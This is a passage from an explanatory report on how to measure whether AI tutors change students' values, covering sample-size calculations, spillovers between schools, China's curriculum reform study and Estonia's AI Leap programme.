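$$k = \frac{15.68}{0.01} \times 0.09325 \approx 147$$

The trial needs 294 schools, with 11,760 students at the end. If home use halves the difference in exposure between the groups and the response is linear, $\delta$ falls to 0.05, and the trial needs 1,170 schools (585 per group), with 46,800 students at the end. The four Haryana districts had only 607 government schools that taught grades 6 to 10.

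Even with unlimited students per school, the trial would need about 880 schools. The intraclass correlation (ICC) and a survey before the trial matter more than the number of students per school.

| Assumptions, with 40 students per school | Schools needed, unexposed controls | Schools needed, contrast halved |
|---|---|---|
| ICC of 0.02 | 140 | 560 |
| ICC of 0.07 | 294 | 1,170 |
| ICC of 0.15 | 538 | 2,150 |
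| ICC of 0.07, adjusted for earlier answers | 166 | 658 |

The last row assumes that students' earlier answers explain half of the variation between schools and a quarter of the variation within them. Dong and colleagues provide such estimates for young children, and *Design Parameters for Socio-Emotional Learning Outcomes* shows how to calculate the sample that an individually randomised trial needs and the smallest effect that a cluster trial can detect. A first survey of students' values is likely to help, since lasting views should predict later answers well. The survey must take place before tutoring begins, or adjusting for it will remove part of the effect.

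Reporting bias also limits how small a difference a trial can measure reliably, because adding schools doesn't reduce the bias. If tutored students exaggerate by 0.02, the error is 20% of a difference of 0.10 but 40% of a difference of 0.05.

To get round this in the long run, the Haryana researchers chose a sample large enough that later surveys could also detect a change in the ratio of girls to boys among the participants' own children. Sex-selective abortion lowers that ratio, which was 834 girls per 1,000 boys in Haryana as a whole. A couple's decision about a pregnancy is better evidence of how they value daughters than what they tell an interviewer, but the researchers have to wait years to observe it.

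### Deworming: effects that reach other schools

Randomising whole schools prevents contamination only if effects stay within each school. In the best-known example of effects spreading further, a deworming programme in Kenya, treating one child could protect others because intestinal worms pass between children. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, argue that trials which assign individual children may "doubly underestimate" the benefits, because they miss the benefit to untreated children and, by using those children as the baseline, understate the benefit to treated ones. In their 2001 working paper, they note that earlier trials of this kind had found small and insignificant effects on education.

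The Kenyan programme treated whole schools, introducing them in a random order. Miguel and Kremer found that it cut absence from school by a quarter, though it didn't improve test scores. Health and attendance also improved among untreated children, both in the treated schools and in neighbouring ones. Because the programme assigned schools rather than pupils, Miguel and Kremer could not use the random assignment to separate a treated school's direct effect from the spillover inside it. They could use it to study spillover between schools, since chance decided how many of a school's neighbours had treatment. In simplified form, the calculation is

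$$Y_j = \alpha + \beta T_j + \gamma N^T_j + \phi N_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $Y_j$ is the outcome at school $j$, $T_j$ is 1 if that school has the programme, $N_j$ is the number of pupils at other schools within a set distance, and $N^T_j$ is the number of those pupils whose schools have it. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures the spillover from each treated pupil nearby. The equation controls for $N_j$ because crowded areas have more treated pupils nearby regardless of which schools are assigned the programme, and may differ in other ways. The constant is $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is chance variation.

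Other researchers later reanalysed the data and found a coding error in the estimates for neighbouring schools, which set off a long dispute about the study. With the error corrected, the short-run spillovers extend 3 or 4 kilometres rather than 6.

Spillovers can also reach children who are too young for school. *Exploiting Externalities to Estimate the Long-Term Effects of Early Childhood Deworming* (2018) followed up children who were less than a year old when their communities received the treatment. Ten years later, their cognitive scores were higher by the equivalent of 0.5 to 0.8 years of schooling, and the effect was nearly twice as large for those whose older siblings had been treated directly. Opinions spread differently from worms, but this result is a good reason to survey siblings, which the Haryana trial did not plan to do.

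### Leaving a gap between schools

Researchers can limit spillover between schools by choosing schools that are far apart before assigning them. They can also draw a buffer around each treated school and leave the untreated schools inside it out of the analysis. A circle with a radius of 6 kilometres covers 2.25 times the area of one with a radius of 4, so overestimating how far effects spread can lead them to exclude many usable schools.

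Removing schools after the draw can also bias the result. In a hypothetical trial, 100 schools are in ten towns, with ten close together in each, and another 100 are isolated rural schools. Researchers assign each school to treatment or control by coin toss, then drop every control school that has a treated school within 4 kilometres. This removes almost all the town controls, because one stays in the trial only if its nine neighbours are also controls, a chance of 1 in 512. About 50 treated town schools and 50 treated rural schools remain, but nearly all the remaining controls are rural. If town students already score 0.20 higher than rural students on the values survey, the treated group will appear about 0.10 ahead even if the programme does nothing.

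Researchers can avoid this by setting the distances between schools before random assignment, as in Haryana, or by weighting each school by its chance of having no treated neighbour, as in exposure mapping. Weighting can't help with schools that are certain to have a treated neighbour. Either way, the result describes schools that are separated from others, and students in a dense city may influence each other more.

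### Why distance contains less online

A buffer works when contact becomes rarer with distance. That assumption is reasonable for the spread of worms, and fairly reasonable for students who meet at a market or on a bus. It is much less reasonable for students who play online games together or share a group chat, because they can message someone 40 kilometres away as easily as someone four kilometres away.

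Suppose that friends at treated schools shift control students' values by 0.04 standard deviations in total, and that every friendship contributes equally. If 80% of those friends live within 4 kilometres, a 4-kilometre buffer cuts the spillover to 0.008. If only 30% do, because most of the contact is online, the same buffer leaves 0.028, even though the researchers exclude just as many schools.

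Researchers could measure online contact better by asking students, before the draw, to name the people they talk to at other schools, in person or online. They could then count how many of those people are at treated schools. That count can replace $N^T_j$ in the equation, and the total number of named contacts can replace $N_j$. The New Jersey survey, which covered only schoolmates, would have missed these ties.

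Students can't name everyone who influences them, though. If a tutored student posts a video about how the tutor made her rethink copying, thousands of students may watch it without knowing her name or her school. Assigning whole regions would keep more friends in the same group, but the video would still reach students in other regions, and few countries have enough regions for a precise comparison.

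## National rollouts: China's textbook reform and Estonia's AI Leap

China has more than 30 provinces and province-level regions, enough to compare some with others. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced a new high school politics curriculum in one group of provinces after another, with the explicit aim of shaping young people's ideology. A reform that will reach every province leaves no permanent control group, but provinces still waiting for it can serve as temporary controls. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used them to test whether the new textbooks changed students' political attitudes. The reform did not involve AI, and political attitudes are not quite the same as values, but the study is still useful evidence on how students' views respond when a whole country changes what its schools teach.

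### Comparing provinces and year groups

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2014) reported in an early draft that they had surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University. Some had started high school just before their province changed its textbooks and others just after.

A difference between the two year groups within one province may partly reflect something that changed students' views across the whole country. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change between the same year groups in provinces that kept the old textbooks. The invented scores below, in standard deviations, are for a question about trust in officials.

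| | Started high school in 2005 | Started in 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province that changed textbooks in 2006 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Province that changed later | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The estimated effect is $0.22 - 0.07 = 0.15$. With many provinces and year groups, researchers make all these comparisons at once by fitting the equation

$$Y_{ipc} = \alpha_p + \gamma_c + \beta N_{pc} + \varepsilon_{ipc}$$

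$Y_{ipc}$ is the score of student $i$ from province $p$ and year group $c$. $\alpha_p$ captures lasting differences between provinces, and $\gamma_c$ captures differences between year groups across the country. $N_{pc}$ is 1 if that year group in that province had the new curriculum and 0 if not, so $\beta$ is the effect of the new curriculum. $\varepsilon_{ipc}$ is everything else that affects the score.

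Cantoni and colleagues read government documents to learn which views the reform's planners wanted to encourage, and found that students' views had often moved that way. Students who had studied the new curriculum saw China's governance more positively, held different views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. In their working paper, Cantoni and colleagues also report greater trust in government officials. The evidence on whether students acted differently was mixed.

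The comparison students also had politics lessons, taught from the old textbooks. The study therefore estimates the effect of replacing one curriculum with another and can't show what political education does to students who would otherwise have none.

### What has to be true for the comparison to work

Like the comparison of counties with good and bad *Sesame Street* reception, this one assumes that, without the reform, the differences between year groups would have been the same in provinces that switched early and late. If an early province introduced another policy for the same year group, the estimated effect of the textbooks would include the effect of that policy.

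The equation also compares provinces that have just adopted the new textbooks with provinces that adopted them earlier, which can understate the effect if it grows over time. Suppose the textbooks shift the first year group in any province by 0.10 and the second by 0.16, because teachers get better at using them. When a late province adopts them, its students move by 0.10, while students in a province that adopted them a year earlier move by a further 0.06. The comparison gives an effect of only 0.04, although the true effect was at least 0.10. Researchers can avoid this by using only provinces that have not yet adopted the textbooks as controls, which works until every province has switched.

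Surveying only one elite university may also introduce selection bias. The working paper notes that the government changed the college entrance exams along with the textbooks. If the new exams favoured students who had internalised the new material, more of them would have got into Peking University, and the difference between year groups would partly reflect who was admitted. These students had also spent years learning which answers the authorities preferred, so reporting bias is possible here, as it was in the Haryana trial.

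### Contact between year groups

The method also assumes that students taught the old curriculum were unaffected by those taught the new one. A new curriculum normally starts with the students entering high school, so for two years a school teaches it to the younger grades while the older grades finish the old one. The two groups share corridors and often teachers, who may use parts of the new lessons with an older class.

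Contact continued at university, where students from both groups shared a campus. If the new curriculum shifts attitudes by 0.20 and conversation then moves every student a quarter of the way towards the campus average, the two groups end up 0.15 apart and the study understates the effect. If talk about the new ideas instead moves everyone by 0.05 in the same direction, the groups stay 0.20 apart. The estimate of the curriculum's direct effect is then correct, but it leaves out the 0.05 that every student gained from those conversations.

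Researchers could test for contamination by leaving out the year groups closest to the change, whose students had the most contact with each other at school. A larger estimated effect without them would suggest contamination, though it could also mean that the effect grew as teachers gained experience.

Contamination from students studying the new textbooks at home was probably small. Students in provinces with the old textbooks had little reason to do so, since their exam did not cover the new ones. Year groups therefore differed almost completely in their exposure to the new textbooks, and such a difference is hard to achieve with chatbots.

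### Estonia gives its upper secondary schools a tutor

Estonia's national AI programme had no such contrast. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research announced AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) on 25 February 2025 in *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. Its student app is an AI tutor based on ChatGPT that asks students questions to help them reach answers themselves. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, teachers got access several months before students, partly because the law did not yet allow AI apps in formal instruction. Parliament amended the law in December 2025.

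| When | Who got access | To what |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Upper secondary teachers | Paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, with training |
| October–December 2025 | About 900 students | A test of the learning app |
| Late January 2026 | About 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 | The learning app |
| 2026/27 school year | All upper secondary grades and vocational schools | The learning app |
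| 2026/27 school year | Teachers of grades 5 to 9 | AI tools and training |

AI Leap's operations chief told an Irish parliamentary committee that joining is voluntary for schools, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. TI-Hüpe's *TI-hüppe programm 2025/26* (2026), a presentation of the first year, reports that 154 of 156 upper secondary schools joined, but only 130 had signed up for the student app by May 2026. Schools without the app would make a poor control group, because whatever kept them from signing up may also affect their students' views.

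Many students with access to the app did not use it. By May 2026, TI-Hüpe had invited 19,674 students, of whom 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 (29% of those invited) used the app that month. In November, *TI-Hüpe otsib kahe miljoni euro eest koolide AI-rakenduse edasiarendajat*, from the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, reported about 3,200 weekly users, one in six of the students with a licence. Students told reporters that they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answered faster. In TI-Hüpe's survey, 182 students gave the app an average of 3.07 out of 5, and their main complaint was that it asked too many questions.

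Estonian students had been using other chatbots for years. A study from early 2024, cited by Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), found that 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for learning. Apolitical gives a range of 64% to 90%. Teachers were slower to adopt AI, and in late 2024, 47% said they had never used it in their work. By spring 2026, 95% of the nearly 800 teachers in a survey of the AI Leap programme were using AI.

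For most students, then, AI Leap added a second chatbot that responds differently from the first. If their values change afterward, the causes could include the new chatbot, their teachers' own AI use, new homework rules or the ChatGPT accounts they already had.

### What the Estonian study is testing

Jaan Aru, the University of Tartu scientist who leads the evaluation, told a committee of the national academy of sciences in October 2025 that the ideal study would randomly assign schools to treatment and control, but that this was impossible for political and ethical reasons, according to minutes from Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia (2025). He planned to follow students' learning over the school year and to analyse their chats for signs of change in motivation, reflection and metacognition (how students plan and monitor their own thinking).

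Five months later, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) announced that a randomised controlled trial was under way. OpenAI describes the trial as a way to validate measurement tools it developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. It separately mentions a study of those tools with nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months. Apolitical's case study, written partly with AI, describes a large randomised trial of the app's effect on learning.

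Neither account gives the unit of assignment or the comparison group. Aru had ruled out randomising schools, so the researchers may have randomised students or classes. The groups might differ in which version of the app they use, how much encouragement they get or when they start, and the effect being measured would depend on the design.

The number of participants is also uncertain. OpenAI's figure of nearly 20,000 is close to the number of students with access, while TI-Hüpe counts more than 9,000 in the study. The smaller figure may include only the students who agreed to take part.

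*Ivo Visak: enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*, an ERR article by the programme's head, lists the outcomes as motivation, persistence, self-regulation and learning strategies. OpenAI adds engagement, recall, critical thinking and creativity. None of these measures what students think is right or important. Persistence comes closest, but a student can keep working at a problem because the app withholds the answer, without coming to value effort more.

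Ethicists have considered how the app might influence values but haven't measured it. In September 2026 the University of Tartu's ethics centre published an analysis of twelve risks from AI Leap and the value choices behind the programme. Sutrop writes in *Margit Sutrop: vajame TI-hüppes ka hariduslikku tarkust* that introducing such an app also affects a society's values. TI-Hüpe held 18 discussion events with 950 students on subjects such as loneliness, creativity and identity. These events could suggest questions for a values survey, but they had no comparison group, so they can't show an effect of the app.

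The trial's results do not appear to have been published by December 2026. Visak expected the first substantial answers at the end of that year and said the usage data did not justify claims of better learning. In November, Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* quoted Aru from a meeting of the programme's partners but reported no findings. TI-Hüpe plans to publish interim results in the 2026/27 school year, run a second study cycle and report on the programme's impact the year after.

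### OpenAI as supplier and research partner

OpenAI supplied the app and helped to build the tools for evaluating it, including software that identifies and scores "learning moments" in students' chats. The company says it wants to use the outcomes to improve its models, and its *A consequential moment for AI and education* lists informing the product as one purpose of its research network. Stanford University (2025) announced that OpenAI would share classroom data with the university's researchers for studies of this kind. Estonia wanted such a partnership, and in an interview published by e-Estonia, the programme offered the country to technology firms as "a sort of testbed".

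A company benefits from favourable results about its product, so it matters who chooses which outcomes to measure, holds the data and decides what to publish. Tartu leads the study, which offers some protection. A public analysis plan and independent access to the data would offer more.

Chat-based measures also limit which comparisons researchers can make. Like the Khanmigo logs, they miss what students do with other chatbots, and students who don't use the app leave no chats to score. Researchers can therefore use the logs to compare two versions of the app, but not to compare its users with everyone else. Even between versions, persistence scores are hard to compare if one version makes students persist by refusing to answer. A values survey taken outside the app would avoid both problems.

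OpenAI's contract ends in February 2027, and ERR reports that the foundation behind AI Leap is looking for a supplier to take over in March. If another company wins the contract, students may get a different underlying model halfway through their time at school. Any later change in their answers could come from the new model, another year of home AI use or growing older.

### What researchers can compare when every school has access

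Several comparisons are still possible in a country like Estonia. Home chatbot use affects all of them, but in different ways.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Contamination that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier access against later access | The effect of having the tutor for the extra months | Home chatbots, teachers' own AI use, and talk between students in the two groups |
| One version of the tutor against another | The difference between the versions | Home chatbots, and students who show each other their chats |
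| Randomly encouraged students against others | The effect of the tutor on students who use it only if encouraged | Home chatbots, which the tutor may replace, and talk between classmates |
| Current students against earlier year groups | The combined effect of everything that changed between them | AI that the earlier students used, and its growth since |
| One country against another | The effect of the whole programme compared with the other country's policy | Home chatbots in both countries, if their use grows at different rates |

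Estonia introduced its app grade by grade, which allows a rough version of the Chinese design. Students who were in grades 10 and 11 in spring 2026 got the app, but those in grade 12 did not. A researcher could compare the gap in values between grades 11 and 12 with the gap a year earlier, to allow for age. But both grades were in the same schools, and their teachers had been using AI since August.

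Assigning starting dates by lottery would be better. It might also be easier to accept than a permanent control group, because every school would eventually get the app. If half the schools had started in January 2026 and half in September, researchers could have compared them that summer. The comparison would weaken after September, once both groups had the app. By January 2028, one group would have had it for 24 months and the other for 16. If the effect grew steadily to 0.12 standard deviations after 24 months, the groups would differ by 0.04 standard deviations, and if the app had its full effect within a year, they would not differ.

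Low take-up leaves room for researchers to encourage a random group of students to use the app. Suppose reminders raised monthly use from 29% to 49%. The difference of 0.20 would be large enough for the estimator that researchers applied to *Sesame Street*, but it would measure use of the app, not use of AI. Some of the extra users would come from ChatGPT, so the result would mostly describe the effect of replacing a chatbot that answers questions with one that asks them. This would be useful to Estonia, since the programme exists to offer students this alternative.

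Comparisons with earlier year groups work better when some current students are still without the treatment. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared each class with earlier classes, then compared the differences between randomly assigned treatment and control classes. If chatbots at home had raised or lowered marks everywhere, the effect would have appeared in both groups and cancelled out. The estimated gain in learning was 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Researchers in Estonia can compare students with earlier year groups, but they can't make the second comparison because no schools were randomly chosen to go without the app. A values study would also need earlier students to have answered the same questions.

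Another country could serve as the comparison group in place of the missing schools, but then the treatment group is a single country, however many students it contains. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, each country's average values score drifts between surveys with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between two countries' changes would then have a margin of error of about 0.11, even with perfect surveys. Comparing Estonia with the average of ten countries would reduce the margin only to about 0.08, because Estonia's own drift remains. The effects being studied are probably smaller than 0.08.

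### Two versions of a tutor

A trial that gives every student some version of the tutor avoids the objection that a control group is missing out. It also suits suppliers, who usually want to know which version works better. But it can't detect the effects of anything the versions have in common.

Suppose a survey asks how important students think it is to seek help from teachers and classmates. Version A sometimes suggests asking a teacher, and this raises the score by 0.04 standard deviations. Version B never does, and its confident tone lowers the score by 0.02. Both are also available at any hour and never lose patience, which changes the score by some amount $c$ whichever version a student has. If $\mu$ is the average without a tutor, the expected difference is

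$$(\mu + c + 0.04) - (\mu + c - 0.02) = 0.06$$

Both $\mu$ and $c$ cancel out.

| Common effect, $c$ | Version A against no tutor | Version B against no tutor | Version A against version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

In the top row, both versions make students care less about asking other people for help, and in the bottom row, both make them care more. The measured difference between the versions is 0.06 in every row, however many students take part. If neither version had an effect that the other lacked, the trial would show no difference, and someone could wrongly conclude that the tutor does not affect students' values.

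In Estonia, the head of AI Leap's student programme told Kuulutaja that conversations with students had raised the question of whether they still ask teachers for help and work together, or increasingly turn to AI. Access to any good chatbot could cause such a change, so a trial comparing two versions of a chatbot would probably miss it.

Adding a group without the tutor lets researchers estimate $c$. OpenAI did this in an earlier study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Two groups used different versions of ChatGPT's study mode, and a third used Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the third group, and the gain held for each version separately. In neuroscience, the groups did not differ reliably. Without the third group, OpenAI could have compared the two versions but not learned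 that both helped in microeconomics.

The third group would be less informative in a long study of values. Suppose the common effect, $c$, is −0.15, and students without the school's tutor already get 60% of that effect from chatbots at home. Their score has already fallen by 0.09, so the common effect appears to be only −0.06 when the trial compares the groups.

The unit of randomisation also matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial with 165 students, in which researchers first assigned students to tutoring or to a control group. The platform then assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to an AI model supervised by a human tutor. This design can show whether a student does better on the next problem after one kind of session. As with the Turkish students who had teachers in both groups, it would not work for values, because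 each student has only one set of values, which both kinds of session could affect.

Low take-up also makes differences between versions harder to detect. If 9,000 Estonian students were individually assigned to two versions in equal numbers, a values survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.06. If only 29% used the app and it had no effect on the rest, the difference among users would have to be about 0.20 to produce that average. A difference of 0.06 among users would shrink to 0.017 across all students.

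### Why before-and-after change is not enough

The simplest evaluation would survey students before the app arrives, survey them again a year later and credit the change to the programme. While home AI use is spreading, this doesn't work. The change in the average values score is roughly

$$\Delta Y = \beta_S\,\Delta S + \beta_H\,\Delta H + \Delta O$$

where $\Delta S$ and $\Delta H$ are the changes in AI use at school and at home, $\beta_S$ and $\beta_H$ are their effects per unit of use, and $\Delta O$ is the change from everything else, including being a year older. The surveys supply one number, $\Delta Y$, and researchers need to know three.

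Suppose the importance students place on effort falls by 0.06 in the year the app arrives. The app may have caused the whole drop. Or it may have raised the importance of effort by 0.04 while students' growing use of answer-giving chatbots at home lowered it by 0.10. In the second case, a government that relied on the before-and-after figure might withdraw the app, even though students valued effort more than they would have without it.

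Measuring home use is of limited help. A yes-or-no question would miss most of the growth, since 90% of students had already used AI. Records of hours would give $\Delta H$, but not $\beta_H$, the effect of each hour. Researchers can't estimate $\beta_H$ by comparing heavy and light users, because the two groups differ in other ways, as frequent and occasional viewers of *Sesame Street* did.

The programme may also increase home use. In TI-Hüpe's surveys, the share of teachers who had directed students to AI apps rose from 64% in late 2025 to 68% the following spring, and the share who had changed homework because of AI rose from 66% to 71%. If a teacher's advice leads a student to open ChatGPT at home, the effect of that use is part of AI Leap's effect as a national policy, but not part of the app's effect. Some teachers would have given that advice without the programme.

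Subtracting the change in another country removes the effect of AI use at home only if that effect is the same in both countries. If AI use at home lowers the score by 0.04 in Estonia and by 0.02 in the comparison country, the remaining drop of 0.02 looks like an effect of Estonia's schools. Cantoni and colleagues had to make the same assumption about China's provinces, but it is harder to defend for a technology that students can adopt on their own within weeks.

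Researchers also cannot go back and collect a better baseline. A survey in autumn 2025 would have come before the app's national release, but almost three years after ChatGPT's. Its baseline would already include any change in values that chatbots caused in those years.
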